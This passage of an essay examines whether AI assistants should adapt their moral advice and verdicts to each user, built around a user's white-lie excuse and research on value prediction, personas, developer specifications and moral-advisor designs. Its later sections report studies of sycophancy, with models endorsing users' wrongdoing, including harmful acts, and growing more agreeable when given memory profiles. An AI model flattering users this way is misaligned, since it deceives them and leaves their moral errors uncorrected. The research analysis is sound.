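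Telling an assistant to ask more questions is not enough. *iPrefBench* (2026) tested assistants that operate phones. Prompting them to clarify things before they started made them ask more questions and meet more of the user's requirements, but they got no better at telling necessary questions from unnecessary ones. Giving them more of the user's history led to fewer and better questions, but hardly helped with requirements they could learn only by asking. An assistant would probably also have to ask why a person declined a contribution, since her history shows the refusal but not the reason.

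Sometimes the missing fact is about the world. If she pays only for certified offset schemes, the assistant should look up whether this one is certified instead of asking her. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) includes tasks in which an assistant has to notice that a known preference depends on a fact it doesn't have, and then either ask the user or find out for itself. If the assistant does need to ask her, it can continue with other work until she answers. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) makes this point about several tasks that compete for one person's attention.

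When an assistant makes moral choices for someone, it should consider how a mistake would affect other people as well as its user. If it wrongly declines a carbon contribution, it does its user very little harm, and she can correct the mistake. If it wrongly declines her friend's invitation, the friend may be hurt, and an apology may not undo this. So even if the assistant were 95% sure in both cases, it would make sense to decide about the contribution and tell her afterwards, but to ask before replying to the friend. It should also ask when her behaviour contradicts what she has told it, because more of the same data won't show which to follow.

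## What a conversational assistant should adapt, and how well it can

An assistant that answers invitations for its user will eventually have to talk to her about them. Elena thinks white lies are harmless. A friend has invited her to dinner on Friday, but she would rather stay at home, so she asks her assistant to write a message saying that she has a cold. It does, and she sends the message. An hour later, she asks the assistant whether that was wrong.

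A user's opinion of white lies could affect what the assistant writes for her, how it advises her, and what judgment it gives when she asks for one.

Adapting the message is the easiest of these to justify. The law allows the excuse, and Elena asked for it. A user who hated lying would want a different message, perhaps one saying that she was tired and needed a quiet evening. The friend has some claim to the truth, but no more than if Elena had typed the excuse herself. The assistant should be more careful if she only says "get me out of Friday". Her profile might suggest that she wouldn't mind a lie, but if that guess is wrong, the assistant would send a lie in her name that she didn't want, so it should show her the draft first.

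Advice can also differ between users without becoming dishonest. If Elena mostly thinks about practical consequences, the assistant could point out that her friend may offer to bring soup or run into her at the cinema on Saturday. For a devout user, it could mention what that person's religion teaches about lying. But if Elena never mentions how it feels to find out that a friend has lied, an assistant adapted to her might stop mentioning it too, and its advice would lead her back to the opinion she started with. A reasonable rule is that the assistant may order and word its points to suit her, but shouldn't leave out anything it would treat as important for someone else in the same situation.

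The assistant's verdict on whether an act was wrong should not depend on who asks. Suppose the assistant tells Elena that the excuse wasn't wrong, because white lies are harmless. Her brother, who thinks every lie is wrong, asks his own copy of the assistant about the same message and is told that it was wrong. The assistant has contradicted itself, and neither of them can tell, because each sees only one answer.

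The problem arises only when the assistant presents Elena's opinion as a conclusion it reached independently. It could avoid this without taking a side, either by telling her that the excuse was fine by her own standards, which her brother might accept as true, or by explaining why people disagree about white lies.

Some facts about Elena should still change the verdict. She may have promised this friend never to lie to her again, or the two of them may both understand "I have a cold" as a polite way of saying "not tonight". These facts are part of the situation, whereas her view of white lies is an opinion about it. A designer can test whether an assistant makes this distinction by changing only the opinion in the profile and checking that the verdict stays the same.

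### Autonomy and agreement

The usual argument for adapting to users is based on their autonomy, their right to run their own lives. Elena gets to decide what to tell a friend about Friday, so anyone who acts for her should follow her standards in that decision.

This is a good argument for writing the message, but not for calling the excuse harmless. Elena has the authority to decide what she tells her friend, but deciding that the excuse is harmless doesn't make it so. People often respect decisions they think are mistaken. A man might help a friend move in with a partner he dislikes, but respecting her choice doesn't oblige him to lie if she asks what he thinks of the partner.

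Agreeing with her may even leave her less able to run her own life. Suppose Elena is 70% confident that the excuse was all right, and that she asks an adviser who would say so with a probability of 0.8 if it was and 0.3 if it wasn't. If the adviser says it was all right, her confidence should rise:

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.56 / 0.65 ≈ 0.86

An assistant that always repeats her opinion would have given the same answer whether she was right or wrong, so her confidence should stay at 0.70. But if she thinks the assistant judged the matter independently, she will raise her confidence to 0.86. This is a realistic worry. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some users rate moral advice from language models as highly as advice from people, or trust it more.

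This calculation assumes there is a fact about whether the excuse was all right, which a relativist would dispute. If right and wrong depend on each person's standards, Elena's assistant and her brother's can both be correct. But the honest answer would then be "by your standards, it was fine", and Elena would still be misled if she took it for a second opinion.

People also choose advisers who share their outlook. A Catholic may prefer to ask a priest, and few people would say this makes her less autonomous, but she knows what kind of adviser she has chosen. An assistant that answers as a Catholic because she asked it to is much like the priest. An assistant that has drifted towards her opinions over six months of conversation is different, because she never asked for this and may not have noticed.

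The best autonomy argument for adapting the verdict to each person is that one company's assistant could otherwise have too much influence. If it told hundreds of millions of people that white lies are wrong, it would influence everyday morals more than any priest or newspaper does. This is a serious reason for the assistant to be reserved about contested questions or to set out several views, but a weak reason for it to tell each person what she already thinks.

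### Predicting one person's answers

An assistant can adapt its choices to Elena only if it can predict what she thinks. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) tested how well language models do this. They used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, trust, politics and ethics. They turned its 253 questions into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death", gave each model up to 200 statements that one respondent had endorsed, and asked it which statements the same person would choose on 39 other questions. They repeated this with three different sets of questions for 800 people.

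In the coarse version of the test, the options gave only the direction of an opinion. In the fine version they also gave its strength. These were the percentages of correct predictions:

| Method | Coarse | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4 | 27.9 |
| GPT-4o, told nothing about the person | 54.8 | 33.1 |
| GPT-4o, told only demographic facts | 60.3 | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o, given 200 past answers | 63.5 | 35.6 |
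| The most common answer worldwide | 65.0 | 48.7 |
| The most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7 | 59.5 |
| A small model trained on other people's surveys | 74.7 | 60.6 |

In the coarse version, GPT-4o used 200 of a person's past answers to predict her other answers, and did slightly worse than if it had assumed that she agreed with most of the world. None of the other nine ready-made models did better than that assumption either. In the fine version, GPT-4o predicted less well from the past answers than from a list of facts about the person, such as age and country.

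The majority guess has an advantage because it uses survey responses from about 92,000 other people, which GPT-4o wasn't given. But anyone building an assistant could use the same survey, so the majority guess is a fair baseline in practice. The last two rows also show that past answers contain information about the individual. After Jiang and colleagues trained the small model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, on how other people's answers go together, it did ten points better than the majority guess. Kim and colleagues found something similar with their hierarchical model of the Moral Machine data, which also needed other people's choices to interpret one person's.

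These models are old, and their successors may be better at this. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. But no ordinary user will answer 200 survey questions for her assistant, and a survey answer is only a stated preference.

### Labels, past answers and descriptions

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of telling a model about a person. The study used six collections of ratings, on matters such as political opinions, hate speech and which of two chatbot replies is better. A model predicted each person's ratings given either no information about the person, demographic facts, some of their past ratings, or a "value profile". The profile was a short description of the person's values in ordinary language, which another model wrote after reading the past ratings. The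 researchers trained the predicting model separately for each kind of information and tested it on people it hadn't seen.

They measured how useful each kind was by how much it reduced the model's prediction error. The error on one answer is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. Suppose this probability is 0.50 when the model has no information about Elena, 0.70 when it has her past ratings and 0.64 when it has her profile. The errors are then 0.69, 0.36 and 0.45. The past ratings reduce the error by about 0.34 and the profile by about 0.25, so the profile keeps 73% of the useful information.

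In the four large collections, past ratings predicted best, and the profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in those ratings. Demographic facts usually improved predictions only a little, and most of the improvements were not statistically significant. The exception was American political opinions, where the facts included political affiliation and predicted better than the profiles.

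The profiles contained only information from past ratings, so the ratings themselves were bound to do at least roughly as well. The more useful result is that summarizing them in a few sentences lost little, because Elena could read and correct those sentences. The sentences also seem to affect predictions as a reader would expect. When Sorensen and colleagues showed another model two profiles and two sets of predictions, it matched them correctly 80–96% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

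Neither team tested descriptions people wrote about themselves. A self-description could include things past answers don't show, such as a resolution to lie less, but it could also be flattering. Sorensen and colleagues suggest it may be better for people to create their own profiles, for instance through an interview, because the software's profiles are guesses and several values could explain the same ratings.

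The results for moral judgement are also less direct than they look, because the "raters" in that collection are values, rights and duties rather than people. In one example, about whether it is moral to choose not to get a vaccine, the model predicts "moral" with a probability of 92% when the profile stresses individual liberty, and "immoral" with a probability of 94% when the profile puts the collective good first. Real people are much less consistent than these profiles, and participants in the kidney studies often changed their minds from one week to the next.

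In Jiang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o predicted people's answers about as well from demographic facts alone (60.3%) as from 50 of their past answers (60.6%). A new assistant could therefore start from Elena's age and country, but its errors would fall on the people who differ from their group. If 65% of people like her think white lies are harmless, an assistant that assumes they all do will be wrong about the other 35%. Jiang and colleagues warn that relying on demographics alone risks reinforcing stereotypes. Adding demographic facts to a person's own answers improved GPT-4o's predictions only marginally, so an assistant that has the answers loses very little accuracy by ignoring demographics.

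Researchers still often test labels at the level of countries. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) gives GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models a country label and compares their responses to 101 questions with how people in that country answered the World Values Survey. This test makes sense for a model that has to describe public opinion in Egypt or Mexico, but a model could match a country's answers perfectly and still be unable to predict which of them an individual there would give.

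### Assigned personas

Labels can also change a model's own judgements. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) took 131 relationship dilemmas from *Scruples*, the collection of Reddit posts, choosing ones that divided people evenly. They gave four models personas from a set of 500, each with an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. The models rated who was to blame from 1 (strongly the person who posted) to 5 (strongly the other people). Human opinion averaged 3.

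Political ideology and personality changed the ratings most. Personas on the libertarian left blamed the author least and those on the authoritarian right most. Social class made no significant difference. French personas were more lenient than Chinese ones. In three of the models, every group of personas still blamed the author more than people did, so the persona changed how much blame the author got but not, on average, who got more of it. The fourth model, Qwen3, more often blamed the other people.

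Liu and colleagues point out that many of these differences match findings about real people, but that doesn't make them safe to use. The models may have learned both how conservatives or older people tend to judge and how others write about them, and Liu and colleagues warn that personas can reproduce harmful stereotypes. Even an accurate group tendency would be a poor reason to give a 60-year-old user a harsher verdict than a 20-year-old.

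They also asked the models to imagine being one of the people in the dispute, and both GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick sided with whichever person they were playing. GPT-4o's average rating was 2.72 when it judged from outside, 3.30 when it imagined being the author and 1.82 when it imagined being the author's opponent. Llama 4 Maverick's averages were 2.71, 3.83 and 2.28.

This matters for an assistant that acts for its user. To write Elena's excuse, it has to see Friday from her point of view. If it keeps that point of view when she asks whether she was wrong, it will probably judge her too leniently, even if it has no tendency to flatter. A designer could separate the two tasks by giving the model her profile when it drafts the message but not when it judges what she did. For the judgment, the model would still need the relevant facts, such as the promise to her friend.

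### Bounds and steering

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for limited personalisation in *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals*. They argue that a model trained towards one average standard serves many people badly, and that personalised models could be more useful and give people more control. But such models could also invade users' privacy, reinforce their biases and make them dependent. They therefore propose limits at three levels. Governments would set restrictions that nobody can waive, the model's provider would add its own, and users would adjust the model within those limits.

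This arrangement resembles the L'Aquila group's division between hard and soft ethics, and it works well for preventing an assistant from adapting to a user who wants help with a crime. It is less helpful with Elena's question, because no government forbids the opinion that white lies are harmless, and few companies would. An assistant that mirrored her own view of her excuse would be well within the bounds, unless the company had a separate rule about what the model says in its own voice.

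*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Sorensen and others, distinguishes three ways a model could reflect people's differing values. An "Overton" model presents the reasonable answers side by side. A "steerable" model can faithfully represent a particular perspective when asked. A "distributional" model gives each answer as often as the population does.

The distributional approach would be odd in an adviser. If 70% of people think white lies are harmless, an assistant using it would tell seven users out of ten that Elena's excuse was fine and the other three that it was wrong. The approach makes more sense for simulating a survey. The Overton approach suits Elena's question fairly well, although she may find it evasive if she asked what the assistant thinks.

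Steering is most useful when she knows it is happening. She could ask how a strict Kantian would judge the excuse, or how her friend would probably see it, and an assistant that always answered from its own perspective would be much less help. Steerability also lets people get advice in the terms of their own tradition, even if the model's makers know little about it. The assistant can provide both benefits without secretly choosing a perspective for her based on her profile.

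### One steady character

The alternative is for the assistant to have the same character in every conversation. It could be gentle with one user and blunt with another, and do different things for each, but its honesty and moral judgements would not depend on who was asking.

People could then learn what to expect from it. Elena and her brother could compare answers and argue about them, and outsiders could criticise the company for a verdict that everybody receives. If the assistant took a different moral stance with every user, critics would have trouble finding out what it tells people. A consistent assistant might also be a better adviser for someone who is changing her mind, because it wouldn't hold her to her earlier opinions.

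An obvious objection to a steady character is that a few companies will probably choose it, and a mistaken view would reach every user at once. But a steady character doesn't have to be opinionated. The assistant could tell every user that thoughtful people disagree about white lies, that it thinks small ones usually do little harm, and that it could be wrong. A user who believes that all lies are wrong can accept or reject this. The objection is stronger if the model's makers don't realise that a view is contested, since the model will then present it as common sense.

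Current models' moral judgements are also less consistent than the argument assumes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* reports an experiment that varied how each story was told and how the researchers asked for a judgement, while keeping the moral conflict the same. Superficial changes had little effect on the four models' judgements, but changing the point of view had a large effect. The form of the question also affected the verdict, in many cases changing whether the model blamed or excused the narrator.

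The mood of a conversation can also affect a model's moral judgements. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that positive emotions made seven models judge acts as more acceptable, and negative emotions made them judge acts as less acceptable. There were a few exceptions, such as remorse, which raised acceptability. The effect reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no judgements and was smaller in more capable models. Some models may therefore be more likely to approve of Elena's excuse if she sounds sorry about it.

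Models may adapt to users without being asked to. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Simmons (2022) on "moral mimicry", in which models fitted their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. A developer who wants an assistant with a steady character would therefore have to train and test for it, because leaving out personalisation is not enough.

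An assistant has the most reason to stay the same across users when it gives a verdict, and the least when it makes choices a user has delegated to it. If it declined to write Elena's excuse because it wouldn't tell such a lie itself, it would be applying its own soft ethics to her friendships. It seems best for an assistant to follow the user closely in what it does for her, adapt the emphasis and wording of its advice, and give the same verdict to anyone who asks about the same facts.

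### What developers have published

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. Root rules, such as those against causing serious harm, come first, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, followed by instructions from developers who build products on the model, instructions from users, and finally guidelines. Overriding a user-level default takes an explicit instruction from the user, but context or the user's history with the assistant can be enough to override a guideline.

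OpenAI states that personalisation in ChatGPT and its other consumer products should never override anything above the guideline level. What the assistant remembers about Elena may therefore change its tone, but not its more important defaults. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the rules to take an objective point of view and not to lie at the user level, which is above the guideline level, in the version from early 2025. If they are still there, Elena's record of cheerful white lies can't by itself make the assistant drop its objectivity, though she could explicitly ask it to argue her side.

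OpenAI has changed its position on how far a model should go in challenging people. The first version of its Model Spec, from 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", as listed at the time in Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*. When OpenAI introduced the early 2025 version, it compared the model to an honest human assistant who helps users make their own best decisions, is objective by default and doesn't steer them with an agenda. The release notes for later updates mainly cover teenagers, mental health, emotional reliance on the assistant and false premises, and list no new policy on moral opinions.

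OpenAI added principles for delegated choices in September 2025. An assistant may take only the actions and incur only the costs that the user has agreed to, explicitly or implicitly. It should also prefer reversible steps and tell the user about any that are irreversible. An assistant that pays €5 for carbon based on an inference from an old questionnaire would have to treat that inference as implicit agreement, which seems hard to justify.

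OpenAI's post *our approach to the model spec* (March 2026) gives a reason for following users' instructions. If OpenAI trained its models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is the autonomy argument from the company's side. It too explains why the model should write Elena's excuse, but not what the model should say when she asks whether the excuse was wrong.

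Anthropic answers that question more directly in the new version of the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. Claude may adapt its tone and take on a persona, but its underlying values should stay the same, like those of an actor who plays different parts. Anthropic also holds Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than many people hold themselves to, since Claude shouldn't tell even white lies. This standard covers what Claude sincerely asserts, but not persuasive writing or an answer clearly given within a framework, such as an explanation of what a religion teaches. So Claude could help Elena with her excuse if it saw no real harm in it, but it shouldn't tell her the excuse was fine merely because she would like to hear that.

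Anthropic wants Claude to be as reserved on divisive political questions as a professional who serves the public. By default, Claude should give balanced information without volunteering its opinion, and it may decline to share one when asked. White lies are hardly a divisive political issue, and the constitution leaves much of this to Claude's judgement, so Claude could still answer one user more frankly than another.

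Both documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how closely they follow it. Elena and her brother could run a rougher test by asking their assistants the same question about the same excuse and comparing the answers.

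## Agreement with the user and its effect on moral judgement

Suppose Elena is wrong about white lies, and her habit of inventing colds hurts people more than she realises. She might learn this from her brother, who would call the excuse shabby, or from a friend who saw through it and got angry. If everyone she asked told her such excuses were harmless, she would probably keep making them.

The main worry about fitting an assistant's moral opinions to its user is that her moral errors will last longer. People correct such errors partly through disagreement, and an assistant that shares her ethics will disagree with her less.

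This conclusion also assumes that Elena either consults the assistant instead of her brother or becomes less willing to listen to him. Otherwise, he can still object, however agreeable the assistant is. Some people already seem to consult AI instead of other people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, cite surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers reported having serious conversations with AI instead of people, and nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked it for relationship advice.

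### Whether disagreement corrects people

John Stuart Mill argued that conventional morality can't improve unless some people dissent from it. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, use his argument against machines that would make moral decisions for everyone. In the nineteenth century, such a machine would presumably have adopted the common views about slavery and the role of women, and left nobody with an alternative. Personal assistants threaten dissent differently. Society would stay as varied as before, and Elena and her brother would still disagree about white lies, but each would hear less of the other side.

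Disagreement can also mislead people, as an experiment with ChatGPT suggests. In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) report asking ChatGPT in December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They worded the question in various ways, and ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. Each participant read one of these answers and then judged either whether to divert a runaway trolley towards one person or whether to push a large stranger off a bridge to stop it.

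The advice shifted people's judgements in both dilemmas, and in the bridge case it reversed the majority view. It had about the same effect whether participants thought it came from a chatbot or a moral advisor. Afterwards, 80% said they would have judged the same way without the advice, but the judgements they said they would have made still leaned towards the advice they had read.

Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was. They had planned this exclusion, but people who remember advice may also be the ones it influences most. More recently, *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study, also found that AI advice could change the moral judgements of military cadets, even though their education included training in ethical decisions. The study used one kind of dilemma and did not test whether repeated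 advice changes people's values in the long run.

These studies show that an adviser who disagrees can change someone's mind, but not that the change is for the better. Agreeable assistants are a worry even if only some objections are sound, because people can't learn from objections they never hear.

### How often models take the user's side

The models in Cheng and colleagues' study sided with users even though nobody had adapted them to a particular user. This is a form of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

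Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, and had another model check whether each reply explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. They counted only replies that took a side. On 3,027 everyday requests for advice, people's endorsement rate was 39%, and the models' rate was on average 48 percentage points higher. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the poster in 51% of cases. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature, they endorsed the act in 47% of cases. The paper's main figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than people do, appears to be the average of these three differences (48, 51 and 47), so it is in percentage points.

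The Decoder describes one case in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked if this was wrong. The top-rated human reply explained that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home from a park without bins. GPT-4o told the user they had not been wrong, praised their intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

The Reddit result is weaker evidence of bias toward the user than it looks. The researchers selected only posts whose writers had been blamed by readers, so the human endorsement rate was zero. A model that gave erratic verdicts without favouring the user would also have scored above zero, and the test couldn't measure how often a model blames users who did nothing wrong. When Liu and colleagues used dilemmas that divided people evenly, GPT-4o was slightly harsher on the author than people were. But the gap between models and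 people was nearly as large on everyday advice, where the researchers hadn't selected for guilty users.

### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on how such replies affect the people who receive them. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict where Reddit's readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a model the researchers had made either agreeable or critical. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

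The table gives the average rating after agreeable replies minus the average after critical ones:

| Experiment | Participants | In the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply said to come from a person or from AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

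Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint reported the experiments on tone and on real conflicts, and the published version added the one on the source of the reply. Neither the tone nor the supposed source changed the effect of agreement on these two ratings, so a label saying "written by AI" would probably not protect anyone. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeable ones.

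Agreeable replies mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain their effect. They had more effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. Some participants called a model "fair" or "honest" when it had only echoed them.

The experiments had no neutral adviser, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from agreeable replies making people more self-righteous and how much from critical ones making them more willing to apologise. This hardly matters for the worry about lasting errors, since either way people who heard an objection were more willing to make amends. But the results don't show that an agreeable assistant is worse than no assistant.

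The moral lesson is least certain in the most realistic experiment, because nobody judged who had been at fault in the participants' own conflicts. Some participants may have been right, and someone who apologises too readily to a domineering partner might benefit from a little support. Cheng and colleagues also studied only Americans, and they measured intentions after a single conversation, so they couldn't tell whether anybody later apologised or whether the effect lasted.

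### Training on approval

Participants rated the agreeable replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted their source more and were more willing to return to it. A company that trains its model to earn high ratings will therefore tend to make it more agreeable, even without intending to.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and that it believed this and other changes had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users in small-scale tests before the release had seemed to like the new version.

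OpenAI had made several changes at once, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. But it shows that a company can find a model popular in tests and conclude a few days later that the model has harmed users' interests. The same could happen with an ethical profile that learns from its user's reactions. Elena might give an answer a thumbs-up because it reflects her values or because it excuses her behaviour, and the rating doesn't distinguish between the two.

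### Memory and agreement

Sycophancy matters more to personalisation if it comes partly from what a model knows about its user, and not only from training on other people's ratings. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether knowing more about a user makes a model more agreeable. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot for whatever they would normally ask one, averaging 90 queries each.

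The researchers then gave five models ten everyday conflicts, which they had adapted from Reddit posts whose authors readers had blamed. Each ended with a question like "Was I wrong?". They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest any wrongdoing at all. The models answered without any context, with a student's past conversations, or with a memory profile summarising those conversations. The table gives the share of sycophantic replies without context and the estimated change, in percentage points, when the model had each kind of information:

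| Model | No context | Past conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault with the user in 30% of its replies without a memory profile and in roughly 75% with one. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information about the user. They built the profiles themselves because they had no access to the memory features of commercial assistants. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tests three popular memory systems and reports that such systems may increase sycophancy.

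Neither kind of information made GPT 5.1, the newest model in the study, significantly more agreeable, though it still found no fault in 41% of cases. One model can't establish a trend, but this result suggests that a developer can add memory without making a model more agreeable.

Much of the extra agreement had nothing to do with the students' ethics. Three of the models also became 5 to 15 points more agreeable after reading conversations that contained no information about the student. In the two models the researchers checked, the effect did not depend significantly on how well the model understood the student's personality.

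Students rated from 1 to 4 how closely each political explanation matched their own views. Giving the models the students' past conversations made no significant difference by itself, but the match was closer when the model had guessed a student's politics more accurately. The models seem to have adapted these explanations to what they knew about the students, whereas in the everyday conflicts they mostly just became more agreeable.

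### Sycophancy and faithful adaptation

A sycophantic assistant tells the user what she would like to hear, whereas a faithful one applies her own standards, even if they condemn what she has just done. Suppose Elena thinks white lies are fine as long as nobody loses anything by them. She makes up an excuse to skip dinner with a friend, then learns that the friend had turned down a concert to cook for her. A sycophantic assistant would tell Elena that her friend will understand, but a faithful one would tell her that the excuse was wrong by her own standard.

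Cheng and colleagues' endorsement rates compare models with Reddit's readers, not with the standards of the person asking, so they don't count directly against faithful adaptation. Their experiments on people are more relevant. Participants felt more in the right after reading approval, and nothing suggests that approval would affect them less if it followed from their own principles. A faithful assistant's approval would probably also make people more sure they were right, but the assistant would withhold it when they had broken their own rules.

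People can go wrong by breaking their own standards or by following mistaken ones. Suppose Elena does 20 things she shouldn't, of which 14 break her own standards and six follow from mistaken standards. An assistant perfectly faithful to her standards would object to all of the first group and none of the second. A sycophantic model that approved of half her conduct at random would object to seven of the first group and three of the second. The faithful assistant would correct more errors overall, but none of the ones she is least able to find herself.

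Adapting an assistant to a user's ethics need not prolong her lapses, and may even shorten them, but it does make her mistaken principles harder to correct. This is another reason for an assistant to give every user the same verdict on the same facts.

A faithful assistant could also gradually become sycophantic. Whenever it objects, Elena can reply that it has misunderstood her values. Sometimes she will be right, since any profile contains errors. But if the assistant accepts every correction, her profile will eventually permit whatever she does. It would be safer for the assistant to give more weight to standards she stated before the case arose, when she had nothing to excuse, and to ask her about the conflict before changing the profile.

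### The artificial moral advisor

Philosophers proposed a faithful adviser years before ordinary people had assistants that could act as one. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) begin with someone who wants to recycle an empty cup. She may not know what the cup is made of or where the contents of each bin go, so she often uses the wrong bin and falls short of her own standard. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that people constantly fall short of their own standards because they lack information, let bias distort their judgement, or fail to act on their decisions.

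The artificial moral advisor would gather the facts, apply the user's principles and recommend the option that fits them best. For the woman with the €100 ticket, it could look up what the airline's carbon scheme does with her €5 and tell her whether paying would serve her aims. The L'Aquila group's profile describes how a person makes such choices, whereas the advisor would try to recommend what that person would choose if she were better informed and more consistent.

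Giubilini and Savulescu base the advisor on the "ideal observer" of the philosopher Roderick Firth. This imaginary judge knows every non-moral fact, can keep them all in mind at once, has no interests or passions that could distort its judgement, and is always consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, the advisor depends on the user's point of view, because its advice always has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". A user who has no explicit principles could answer questions until the software had worked some out, or choose a ready-made version, such as one programmed by Catholic experts.

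Even an adviser that used only the user's own principles would sometimes give her unwelcome advice. If she had chosen utilitarian principles, it might tell her to give most of her income to charity. Giubilini and Savulescu think this is a strength, because it would help her towards reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit. She might decide to give a third of her income, or conclude that she isn't a utilitarian after all.

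Advice prompts a user to reconsider her principles only when it surprises her. Giubilini and Savulescu expect the advisor to remember each adjustment, so that later advice comes closer to what she accepts. As the advice fits her better, it will surprise her less often, and she might never notice an error in principles she is comfortable with.

Giubilini and Savulescu also recognise that the advisor would apply a psychopath's principles as efficiently as a saint's. They propose "moral filters" that would stop it from recommending acts such as killing or stealing, and accept that it would then give no useful advice in the rare cases where these acts are justified. The filters would not correct ordinary mistakes, including any that Elena makes about white lies. Giubilini and Savulescu reject relativism, and hope that the advisor could eventually suggest other values and perhaps even persuade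 people. It would then no longer be adapting to the user, and she would need to know this.

Lara and Deckers have two main objections. The first is that the user remains too passive. She provides her values and then accepts or rejects the result, without having to understand how the advisor derived it from them. If the advisor stopped working, she might decide no better than before. The second is that the advisor encourages her to keep her values unchanged, especially if she trusts the machine that applies them. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* adds that people's values often change, and that they may not recognise all the values they hold.

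### The Socratic assistant

Lara and Deckers propose an assistant that asks the user questions. She answers first and makes the final decision. In between, the software checks her facts, points out unclear terms and faulty logic, and tells her about relevant ethical debates and the common-sense view. It could also warn her when she is too tired or hungry to think well, and help her carry out her decision. Lara's *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* develops the idea into SocrAI, a conversational program meant to build the user's own ability to evaluate moral beliefs.

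If Elena told such an assistant that the excuse was harmless, it might ask how she knew her friend had lost nothing by it, whether she would mind if the friend did the same to her, and what would make a lie harmful. These questions could expose a mistake in her principles, whereas a faithful adviser would only apply those principles. They would also give her reasons she could use the next time she wanted to cancel a dinner.

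Questions can still steer people. Somebody has to decide which assumptions the assistant challenges, and a clever series of questions can lead a person to give up a sound belief. Lara and Deckers want the software to avoid favouring any ethical theory, but they also want it to warn users that their judgements should cohere under an ultimate criterion of value. Dancy, the particularist, would reject that demand. If Elena thinks it is fine to lie to spare a friend's feelings but not to save herself trouble, she may have noticed a relevant difference and need no deeper criterion.

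The method also takes time, so it is of little use for delegated choices. Few users would want to discuss the concept of responsibility before paying €5 for carbon. Users may also dislike being questioned. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the adviser that agreed with them, so a company selling a questioning assistant could lose customers to a competitor selling a flattering one.

### Moral skill

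Lara and Deckers also worry about what the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. On this view, moral judgement is a skill that people develop by using it, and they lose practice and confidence if machines take over their decisions. An accurate assistant could have this effect as easily as an inaccurate one. *AI Moral Enhancement* argues that less ambitious tools, which only help people keep track of their moral commitments, do not entirely remove the risk that users will disengage from moral decisions.

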